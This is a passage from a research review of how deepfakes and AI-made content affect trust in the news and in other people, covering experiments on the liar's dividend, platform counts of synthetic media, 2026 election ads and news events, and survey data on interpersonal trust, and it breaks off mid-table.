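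One explanation for the missing effect on concern is that the effect of a four-minute quiz wears off. In that case, fakes would keep trust down only if people were constantly reminded of them. Another explanation is that by 2026 everyone had seen so many AI-made pictures that the quiz no longer taught people anything others did not know. The loss of trust may then have become permanent and spread to everyone, including the control group, so that no experiment of this kind could detect it.

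If the control group had caught up with the treated group, we would expect average concern in 2026 to be near the treated group's 5.72. It was 5.44, slightly below even the 2025 control group's 5.50. This favours the explanation that the effect faded, which also fits the disappearance of the extra visits within three weeks. The evidence isn't decisive, because the 2026 sample consisted of different people, who may have been calmer to begin with, and because people can stop worrying about fakes while still knowing that they are hard to spot.

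### What people say and what they do

If institutional trust is a readiness to rely on an organisation, these readers may not have lost any. They rated the newspaper slightly lower, then visited it more often and were more likely to keep paying for it. Their behaviour is arguably a better measure of that readiness than their ratings. Readers judge one outlet at a time when they answer a survey question about trust, but they have to choose among the existing outlets to get their news, so they can think less of all of them and still rely more on the best one.

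Visits are also an imperfect measure of reliance. A reader who has become suspicious may open the newspaper more often to check it against other sources, and many people look at social media every day without believing much of what they see. Emily Bell goes further in the Columbia Journalism Review, writing that trust is unrelated to commercial viability and often the inverse of it. Polls showing a fall in trust are therefore poor evidence that people are abandoning the news, and people may keep reading it without believing it.

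Some experiments suggest that use can fall along with trust. *It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 637 participants, perceiving misinformation in traditional and social media news lowered intentions to consume news from any source. Intentions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The German readers, for example, did not say they would pay more for their newspaper, but fewer of them cancelled. A more interesting difference between the studies is that people who see misinformation in traditional news have a reason to avoid newspapers, while the German readers took a quiz about pictures in general, from a newspaper that promises to check them.

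An experiment with 2,870 British adults supports the same conclusion. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) paired the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI-made image. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. People's beliefs about the picture seemed to matter more. Those who thought it was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. Many people mistook the real photograph for an AI-made one.

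Adena and colleagues did not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to assume that it used AI. Still, the finding fits the model's condition that outlets can gain from fakes only if they keep them out of their own coverage. Readers may turn to a newspaper when they think fakes are common elsewhere, but leave it if they suspect, rightly or wrongly, that its own pictures are fake.

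## Experiments on calling true evidence fake

In the British newsletter experiment, many people mistook a real photograph for an AI-made one. Someone embarrassed by a real recording can benefit from encouraging that kind of mistake, and Chesney and Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. Researchers can't measure it from real cases, because nobody knows how voters would have judged the same politician if he had responded differently.

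Experimenters can estimate it. They show everyone a true story about a politician's misconduct, then randomly assign people to read different responses from that politician. One group reads a false claim that the story is fake. Other groups read an apology, a plain denial or nothing. Everyone then rates the politician, and the dividend is a subtraction:

liar's dividend = support after the false claim − support after another response

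The response that an experiment compares with the false claim determines what it measures. Comparing the claim with silence shows whether it helps the politician at all. Comparing it with a plain denial isolates what he gains by alleging misinformation, and comparing it with an apology shows what he gains by lying instead of admitting the truth.

### Five American experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five of these experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each story was about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two experiments, some people watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read its transcript. In the other three, everyone read text.

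They tested two kinds of false claim, and Williamson quotes both in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. One appeals to informational uncertainty: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other tries to rally the politician's supporters by blaming his enemies: "my opponents would say anything to hurt me".

Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him. In the two experiments that used both text and video, the false claims changed support by these amounts compared with silence:

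| | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty claim | +0.19 SD | +0.24 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Rallying claim | +0.15 SD | +0.21 SD | No clear effect | +0.14 SD |

Across the four experiments that compared the claims with silence, the average gain after a text report was 0.17 SD for the uncertainty claim and 0.21 SD for the rallying claim, which are moderate effects for a statement of a sentence or two. In February 2021, 44% of people who read about the remark and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of people who read a false claim.

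The difference between text and video is less certain than it looks. In February 2021, the differences between the two were only just statistically significant. In November 2022, the gain from the rallying claim after a video was statistically indistinguishable from the gain after text. The politician's wording also differed, because he called the text report "false and misleading" but called the video a deepfake, which implies that someone went to the trouble of making one. People may have found that harder to believe, whatever they thought of video as evidence.

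Rini's theory implies that denials will eventually work as well against video as against text. Results moved in that direction between 2021 and 2022, but for only one of the two claims. The later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey company.

### Whose opinion changed

Schiff and colleagues expected the rallying claim to work mainly on the politician's own party. After text reports, it raised support by 0.28 SD among supporters of his party and by 0.17 SD among supporters of the other party. The difference between these groups was no longer clear when the analysis included only people who had passed the attention checks.

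These averages combine different changes in the two parties. The paper's supporting material gives the full range of answers from a text-only experiment in November 2022. There, a false claim won the politician some supporters in his own party, but mostly made people in the other party less hostile. In his own party, 31% of people were willing to support him when he stayed silent, compared with 40% after the uncertainty claim and 49% after the rallying claim. In the other party, 42% strongly refused to support him when he stayed silent, compared with 31% and 28% after the uncertainty and rallying claims respectively, but the share willing to support him did not rise.

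Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that partisanship matters more than technology when someone disputes a recording. The results above only partly support this, since the claims influenced both parties. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) provides better support. When asked to tell real political videos from deepfakes, people often mistook a real one for a fake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The data come from autumn 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, so partisans were ready to doubt damaging footage before today's video generators existed.

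The evidence is weaker for Chesney and Citron's prediction that greater awareness of deepfakes would help liars. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of Schiff and colleagues' participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the rallying claim began to work against video. But among supporters of the other party, it worked better on people less familiar with deepfakes, which is the opposite of what the prediction implies.

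It is also unclear whether the claims worked by making people doubt the story. In three of the experiments, they had no clear effect on belief in the scandal. In a fourth, which used the more precise question of whether the politician "really said" the words, belief was 44% after silence, 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. Some people may have doubted the remark, while others may have believed it and liked the politician better for fighting back.

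### No measurable loss of trust in the media

Schiff and colleagues expected the false claims to lower trust in the media, which they measured by asking people whether they trusted the media and thought its reporting was fair. Neither claim measurably changed trust in any of the four experiments, compared with the politician staying silent. A politician can therefore benefit from existing distrust without measurably increasing it.

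For the uncertainty claim after text reports, the experiments' four estimates were −0.046, −0.076, +0.018 and −0.028 SD. Their precision-weighted average is −0.03 SD, and the true effect is probably between −0.08 and +0.01 SD. A loss as large as the gain in support, 0.17 SD, is very unlikely, but a loss of 0.05 SD, about what the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers showed after the AI quiz, is still possible.

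The result is different when the comparison is with an apology. In October 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 2,996 people to read the uncertainty claim, a plain denial or an apology after a text report. These are the differences from the apology:

| | Support for the politician | Belief in the scandal | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty claim | +0.10 SD | −0.33 SD | −0.12 SD |
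| Plain denial | +0.05 SD (could be chance) | −0.25 SD | −0.09 SD |

If trust is about the same after a false claim as after silence, the most likely explanation for the last column is that apologies raise trust, because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right. This experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

If this explanation is right, synthetic content could cause an attributable decline in trust even though no one's trust had fallen. If deepfakes persuaded politicians who would once have apologised to call the evidence fake instead, the media would lose the boost in trust that an apology gives them. Trust would then be lower than it would have been without synthetic content. We cannot tell from the experiment how many politicians would make that switch, and some would have denied everything anyway.

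### Genuine video can be discredited too

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it was too early to conclude that false denials don't work against video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring during a speech. Half saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and the rest saw Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

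People rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. Phelan averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey averaged 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim's overall advantage over the apology was about 1 SD, ten times what Schiff and colleagues found for text.

The two sets of video experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Schiff and colleagues | Grohmann and colleagues |
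|---|---|---|
| When | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | Thousands of American adults | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Video | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speech |
| Deepfake claim compared with | Silence | An apology |
| Outcome | Willingness to support the politician | Perceived leadership ability |

The most important difference is probably in the comparison groups. Illness or tiredness could also explain slurred speech, but an apology removes most of the doubt that the person was drunk. Politicians who apologized scored about 3, well below the middle of the scale, while those who claimed the evidence was a deepfake scored close to the middle. The apology may have lowered ratings more than the lie raised them, but only a comparison with a group that saw no response could show whether it did.

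The dividend does not always look larger when the claim is compared with an apology instead of silence. In the American experiments with text, the uncertainty claim had a smaller advantage over an apology (0.10 SD) than over silence (0.17 SD), so apologising for an offensive remark may have helped a little. Admitting to being drunk at work is less likely to help, particularly when the question is whether someone is competent and reliable.

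Grohmann and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that about half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to their viewers. Someone who remembers a politician's remark from the news has good reason to reject his claim that he never made it. German participants were unlikely to know the clips from Texas and Connecticut. They also had no party loyalty at stake and could not vote for either politician.

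Deepfakes were also better known by 2024, which may have made the claim more believable. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the date.

The deepfake claim did make people more doubtful that the video was real. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), Phelan's clip scored 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology. Comey's scored 4.12 and 3.32. The midpoint, 4, meant "undecided", so people who read Phelan's apology were still unsure, on average, whether the video was real. The researchers defined deepfakes for participants just before asking, which may have encouraged doubt.

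The researchers estimate that belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gain in the politicians' perceived leadership, or about a sixth. This estimate is uncertain because they randomly assigned the statements but not whether people believed the video was fake. People who liked a politician may have been more willing to believe that it was.

The deepfake claim had no clear effect on trust in the media, as in the American experiments. This result adds little evidence because a sample of 182 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 SD or more. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.

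### When someone else calls the video fake

An accused politician has an obvious motive to lie, so a false claim that real evidence is fake might do more damage when it comes from a neutral source. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, placed a false warning before some genuine videos, saying that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Actors played the people in the videos, so participants could not have seen the footage before.

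The first test, in the United States in April 2023, used a real, secretly filmed video of an official admitting that he had taken a bribe. People rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.18 with no warning and 1.29 with a false warning that the video was fake. The share who thought him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%, so most people still relied on it after the warning.

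A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered the average to 1.49, an effect not clearly different from that of the false flag. Yet the warning did not make people more likely to say that this video was a deepfake. A liar might therefore gain something just by reminding people that deepfakes exist.

In the United Kingdom in September 2024, the false warning had no clear effect. In the video, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and belief in her confession averaged 2.00 without the warning and 1.56 with it. The difference could be due to chance, and the warning didn't measurably increase suspicion that the video was fake. But with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that false accusations become more effective every year.

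Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, used a fabricated fact-check instead. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, a senior EU politician, promoted the European Green Deal, a set of climate policies. Some participants then read that the video was a deepfake, and others read that its claims were inaccurate. Both versions lowered the video's credibility, and the effect remained three days later, but neither changed support for the policies.

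In the first round, the false fact-checks lowered the video's credibility more among people who considered climate change urgent than among climate sceptics, perhaps because the former cared more about getting the facts right. This also suggests that false accusations persuade more than just the people who want to believe them.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. In the first round, two of the groups that had not yet read any fact-check gave the video different ratings, although they had seen the same thing. This suggests that chance noticeably influenced the other comparisons too.

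### Whether the liar needs AI

The most consistent evidence for a liar's dividend has little to do with AI. In the American experiments, politicians' false claims worked best against text reports. The politicians called those stories "false and misleading" without mentioning deepfakes, so a politician could have made the same claim about a newspaper article decades ago.

A plain denial also worked nearly as well. The uncertainty claim raised support by 0.06 SD more, a difference that could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the dividend may be no larger today than in the past. They also suggest that plain denials may have become more effective because people now expect misinformation. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no comparison group from an earlier period.

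The Dutch results are similar. Calling the Timmermans video a deepfake damaged its credibility no more than calling its claims inaccurate. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the deepfake accusation to do more harm, but people found that accusation less believable.

AI should make the most difference when the evidence is a video. Before deepfakes, a politician who had been filmed could hardly deny the event, because he would have had to explain the film. Grohmann and colleagues say this is why they used an apology as the comparison. The best test would show everyone the same damaging video and compare a deepfake claim with a plain denial. None of these experiments did that. The Dutch experiment comes closest, but its comparison was an accusation that what Timmermans said was inaccurate, not a denial that he said it.

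Most of the dividend measured so far would therefore probably exist without synthetic content. The part that depends on AI is the ability to dismiss a real video as fake. The evidence for that part is mixed, and most of the experiments are small.

### Repeated claims, fact-checks and proof

In all these experiments, people read one false claim that a piece of evidence was fake. Real politicians repeat such claims, and others copy them. Grohmann and colleagues ask whether the claims eventually stop being credible and begin to hurt the liar. It would be rational to stop believing denials if guilty politicians denied everything as readily as innocent ones.

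Repeated claims could also damage trust more than a single claim does. If each claim lowered trust in the media by 0.03 SD, the average estimate above, and the losses added up, ten claims would lower it by 0.3 SD, close to the effect of the alarming article about AI in Dobber and colleagues' experiment. But the losses might fade between claims, or people might stop listening. The only evidence here about duration is the three-day follow-up in the Netherlands, which measured the credibility of one video.

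Fact-checks may remove the liar's dividend. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's uncertainty claim with a statement from a non-partisan fact-checker that the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". Compared with the group whose politician stayed silent, support was 0.08 SD higher without the fact-check and 0.01 SD lower with it. This is encouraging, but the 0.08 SD gain was small enough to be chance.

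The fact-check also came last, which rarely happens in politics. People don't necessarily look for corrections, either. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked the links about spotting fakes that the researchers offered at the end. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues still recommend that fact-checkers examine politicians' denials as well as the original stories, which seems sensible because it would take little effort.

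None of the experiments tested the effect of a forensic expert's opinion, the output of detection software or a digital signature proving where a recording came from. A theoretical model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that once most genuine recordings carry signatures, the liar's dividend will vanish for signed recordings and grow for unsigned ones. Someone who films a crime on an old phone could then find it harder to convince people that the video is real. The prediction assumes that people understand and trust the signatures, which an experiment could check.

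The experimenters also chose politicians who were out of office, unknown to participants or fictional, partly to avoid influencing real votes. Voters know much more about a politician in power, which could help or hurt him. In 2023, a Sudanese politician falsely claimed that a recording of him was AI-made. Only 1.9% of the responses analysed in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) accepted his claim, and some people replied that they had long known what he was like.

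## Recorded cases of fakes in circulation and of genuine footage called fake

In an experiment, the researchers decide who sees a fake or reads a denial. Outside the laboratory, any effect on trust also depends on how many people come across synthetic content and how often. Researchers have published many counts of synthetic content, but a count means little without the total it is part of.

### How much people see

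The largest numbers are counts of AI videos made, and they are a poor guide to how many people see them. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up mostly figures that the companies publish and estimates that people generate at least 6.2 billion AI videos a year. About 3.8 billion come from a single product, Grok Imagine. The total is less than one video a year for each person on Earth. Many of these videos never leave the account of the person who made them, and one popular fake can reach more people than a million unpopular ones.

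*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. The researchers searched for keywords linked to risks that EU law asks platforms to reduce, such as harm to elections or public health. They examined 400 of the posts they found and judged 43 (11%) to be deepfakes under the EU's definition, which covers realistic fakes of places and objects as well as people. Only 14 of the 43 had an AI label from the platform, so about 7% of the posts examined were unlabelled deepfakes.

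Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the 11% is not a rate for whole platforms, because they searched for risky topics. It is still lower than the 17% of false headlines that the least exposed people saw in the experiment by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a feed also contains falsehoods unrelated to AI.

Among the deepfakes with view counts, the median had 160,000 views but the average was 8 million, so a few posts attracted most of the views.

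*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines Community Notes, the corrections that X users write on posts they consider misleading. Of about 152,000 notes on images and videos between 2021 and January 2026, 69% concerned genuine material with a misleading caption and 14% concerned AI-made material.

The 14% is an average over five years, and the number of notes about AI-made material was rising quickly by the end, particularly for video. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among all posts with notes, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common.

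Every method of counting leaves something out:

| Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Platforms' labels | Many fakes. In tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled only 61% of AI-made uploads that carried standard hidden markings |
| Experts who inspect posts | The most realistic fakes. Five posts that the experts had not classed as AI-made carried a platform's AI label |
| Users' notes | Fakes that nobody noticed, and posts that X or their authors later removed |
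| Fact-checkers' lists | Claims that nobody chose to check, and usually the number of people who saw them |
| Detection software | Output from newer generators, which Chrysidis and colleagues found harder for software to recognise |

The problem in the last row makes trends especially hard to track, because a count based on old detection software could stay flat while the number of fakes rose. These counts also give almost no information about private messages or AI-written text, which may be where people encounter synthetic content most often.

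### Elections

*(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) cites an analysis that found AI-made election content in 80% of the 50 countries that held national elections in 2024. Because the figure counts countries, a country with one cloned voice that few people heard counts as much as a country with a thousand popular videos. The figure is therefore compatible with Simon and Altay's conclusion that AI had no outsized effect on those elections.

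Later counts are of individual posts, but they give no total to compare them with. A Purdue University laboratory has catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts with fake political images or videos since the start of 2025, according to Schonauer (2026), in *In Focus*. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that researchers found at least 40 AI-made political items that went viral in Brazil between February and June 2026. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) cites a count by the rating company NewsGuard, which found 32 false claims about the US midterms appearing 432 times across 12 platforms. NewsGuard did not say that all of the claims involved AI.

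The US midterms of November 2026 offer a better denominator, which is money. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, looked for ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. It found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The totals for 2026 were far larger:

| When | Known AI ads | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million |
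| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | | $187 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October row is from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The last is from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* by Deck (2026), who credits the journalism institute Poynter.

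Spending on AI ads grew more than 3,000-fold in two years but was still a small share of the total. In May, it was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion campaigns had spent on races for Congress and governor. Winslow, in *Study*, reported a projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the cycle, and the $187 million for AI ads is 1.6% of that. The project's researchers say they undercount AI ads because they rely on disclaimers, news reports and what their own staff notice. Even if the true figure were five times as high, AI ads would account for about 8% of projected spending.

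The count includes any ad with detectable AI-made visuals, and only some of these ads were deepfakes. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a "hyper-real" video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact reports that in one of them, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past him. By mid-October, only 27% of the known AI ads carried a disclaimer.

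Talarico won his election. He was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). His victory is weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost races at every level that year and he might have won by more without the ads. It doesn't show whether the ads affected trust.

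Ads like these could lower trust in the politicians who run them. In a poll Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. A voter who catches a campaign doing this can reasonably trust it less, and may still trust genuine footage as much as before.

### Propaganda that passes for news

AI also helps propagandists write more. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

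This is some of the best evidence that generative AI has increased the output of a real operation, but it is a before-and-after comparison of one site, and the site's owners may have changed other things at the same time. Most of the extra articles may also have had very few readers, if Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that demand limits the spread of misinformation.

One way around that limit is to place the articles in outlets people already read. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The operatives offered the stories to small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Although the number of stories is tiny,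 a reader who learns that her local paper printed one has a good reason to trust it less, because it failed to check who wrote the story.

### Fakes and real footage in the same news event

Three events in 2026 came closer than any election to the situation Rini's theory addresses, in which people can no longer tell which recordings to believe.

On 3 January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An AI-made image of him between uniformed American agents spread widely before any genuine picture of him in custody appeared. Google's software detected the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add, which confirmed that the image was AI-made. AI-made videos of Venezuelans weeping with gratitude also circulated, as did old footage with new captions.

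President Trump then posted a real photograph of Maduro, blindfolded aboard a US warship. People had reason to hesitate over it because they had just seen a convincing fake of much the same scene, and Trump's account had often posted AI-made pictures. Most people wanted to know whether Maduro was in custody, and his appearance in a New York court two days later proved that he was, without anyone having to authenticate the photograph.

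Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. AI-made photographs and videos spread rapidly after their deaths. Biometric Update attributes this more to timing than to technical quality, since people saw them before verified information was available. One widely shared picture of Pretti's last moments was a frame from a bystander's video that someone had sharpened with AI. The software added false details and left one agent without a head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture in the Senate.

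The bystanders' videos were real. There were several, shot from different angles, and Rini considers that kind of evidence hard to fake overnight. A separate video showing Pretti scuffling with federal agents 11 days before his death had no such support at first, and some people dismissed it as AI-made. A lawyer for his family confirmed that it showed him.

After the war in Iran began at the end of February, many AI-made videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv circulated alongside real footage of strikes in Iran and Israel. In March, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. People who believed it pointed to a frame from a genuine press conference in which he seemed to have six fingers, a flaw once common in AI-made images. He replied with a video from a café in which he held up both hands. Some people called that fake too, although the café had pictures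 of his visit.

The six fingers case shows that teaching people to look for visual flaws can lead them to mistake a blurred frame of a real hand for a fake.

Outside evidence settled these disputes, whether a watermark, a court appearance, footage from other cameras or accounts from people who had been there. Nobody measured how many of the people who saw the fakes or doubted the real footage heard the outcome, or whether those people trusted the news less a month later.

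We also can't tell from such events how often people doubt genuine footage. People remember them because something went wrong, whereas journalists don't report that everyone believed a real video. Nobody has counted how many genuine news videos receive wide attention. Suppose journalists report 20 cases in a year of the public doubting one. That would be one in ten if 200 genuine videos received wide attention that year, but one in a thousand if 20,000 did.

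### Real recordings called fake

The clearest early evidence of such doubts comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed posts about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022, drawn from a collection of 4,869. The war had produced deepfakes, including a crude one in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his troops to surrender. But much of the misinformation in the posts came from people who called genuine media fake. Some believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. People made similar claims about Netanyahu four years later.

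Twomey and colleagues collected only posts that mentioned deepfakes, so their sample overrepresents people who were already thinking about them and can't be used to estimate what share of all users doubted real videos. Some of the doubters might have called the same footage staged even if they had never heard of AI. The study does establish that concern about deepfakes was leading people to publicly doubt real videos in 2022, before most people could make a fake themselves.

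Lawyers were also early to cite deepfakes as a reason to doubt recordings. The family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 while using Tesla's driver-assistance system, sued the company and cited recorded remarks by Elon Musk about how safely its cars could drive themselves. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, saying that Musk, as a public figure, was the subject of many deepfakes. The judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ruled that the family's lawyers could question Musk under oath. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

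Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial for the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested that evidence against him might be fabricated, but the jury also heard from witnesses, including Reffitt's own son, and convicted him on every count in 2022. In both cases, the court could test the claim. Rule-makers have since debated special procedures for these disputes.

In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies had their own pictures. In September 2025, he said that a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI-made, although his own press office had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might blame AI. The evidence contradicted both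 claims, but neither seems to have done him much harm.

In 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two damaging audio clips of him were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged one clip authentic but could not agree on the other. By then he had lost the finance ministry but remained in the government. Schiff and colleagues note that experts have reached no definite conclusion in several such disputes and that detection software has proved unreliable.

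In most of these examples the denial failed, whereas in experiments politicians gained some support by falsely denying text reports. The difference may come from how cases are recorded. A false denial becomes well known when somebody proves it false. If a politician convinces everyone that a genuine recording is fake, researchers will record it as a deepfake, if they record it at all.

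## Trust between people when a message may be AI-written

Counts of fakes on public platforms leave out private messages, where AI may change how people see each other. Someone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a friend's apology may doubt the apology, think less of the friend, or become warier of people in general. Polls going back decades cover only the last of these, trust in people in general.

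### Fifty years of declining trust in other people

In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to *Americans' Trust in One Another*, a Pew report by Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025). *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned essay from Well-Being in America that uses the survey's data, gives 26% for 2022 and 24.8% for 2024.

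About 95% of the fall since 1972 had therefore happened by 2022. The further drop of about one point by 2024 could easily be chance.

The decline was steep between 2018 and 2022, at 8 points, but some of that drop may come from a change in how the survey was conducted. Interviewers met most respondents in person until 2018, and the survey then moved largely online. People may admit to distrust more readily online than to an interviewer in person. Pew considered the change serious enough to leave the survey's 2021 figure out of its report.

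Other surveys, which ask the question in different ways, show little change:

| Survey and question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: most people can be trusted, or you can't be too careful | 34% (2018) | 25% (2024) |
| Pew: most people can be trusted, or most people cannot | 52% (2018) | 55% (February 2025) |
| Pew: can trust most people "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | About 60% (2018) | About 60% (March 2025) |
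| Marquette University Law School: trust in most people | 55% (2021) | 51% (November 2025) |

The Marquette figures come from the Badger Institute, a think tank in Wisconsin. If about 1,000 people answered each of the two polls, a 4-point fall could be due to chance.

Pew also asked 36,908 people the General Social Survey's trust question in 2023 and early 2024, and 34% said most people can be trusted. That is 9 points above the General Social Survey's 2024 figure, so the method of asking affects the level. Answers to the questions that Pew repeated are a better guide to change, and they show no sign that trust in other people fell after generative AI became common.

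Pew asked the same 4,451 people in March 2020 and February 2025 whether most people can be trusted. Over those five years, which included a pandemic and more than two years of ChatGPT, 14% gained trust and 11% lost it, so trust did not fall overall in this group. The second survey was too early to detect any effect of the video tools that spread later in 2025.

### Why the decline began long before AI

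Much of the long decline in trust seems to come from one generation replacing another, which can lower the average even if nobody changes their mind. Silver and colleagues found that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before. In Pew's large survey, 44% of people aged 65 and over said most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those under 30.

A rough calculation shows that this could be enough to explain the older trend. If young adults who are 18 points less trusting replace about 1.5% of the adult population each year, average trust falls by:

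0.015 × 18 points = 0.27 points a year

The actual fall between 1972 and 2018 was 12 points, or 0.26 points a year. The close match is partly luck, since the age gap has not always been 18 points and people may become more trusting as they age. Still, this earlier decline can be explained without a sudden cause such as a new technology.

Trust also varies with income and neighbourhood. About one in five Americans with a household income under $30,000 say most people can be trusted, compared with half of those with $150,000 or more. In Pew's panel, people who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust over the five years. People who say that crime, drug addiction or poverty is a major problem where they live are also less trusting. People who live among many college graduates are 7 percentage points more likely to trust others than similar people who live among few. These are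 associations, and Silver and colleagues do not claim that inequality or any other social change caused the decline.

In the United Kingdom, Singapore, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany, trust between people has risen by roughly 10 points or more in 20 years, according to the World Values Survey. People in these countries use much the same online platforms as Americans, so the internet alone is a poor explanation for the American decline. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

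### Readers who suspect that AI wrote a profile

Experiments can show how trust in a message affects trust in the person who sent it. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked Americans to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb. Participants read ten short profiles and rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written every profile, and the researchers changed only who participants believed had written them.

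In the first experiment, half of the 389 participants thought AI had written all ten profiles, and the other half thought the hosts had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6, so hosts do not seem to be rated lower when readers believe all of them used AI.

In the second, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. However, participants who already disliked a profile may have been quicker to assume that AI wrote it.

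The third experiment dealt with this problem. The researchers first found 15 profiles that people tended to think were AI-written and 15 that they tended to think were human. They then randomly assigned 208 new participants to four groups, whose average ratings were:

| What participants were told | Human-looking profiles | AI-looking profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
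| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
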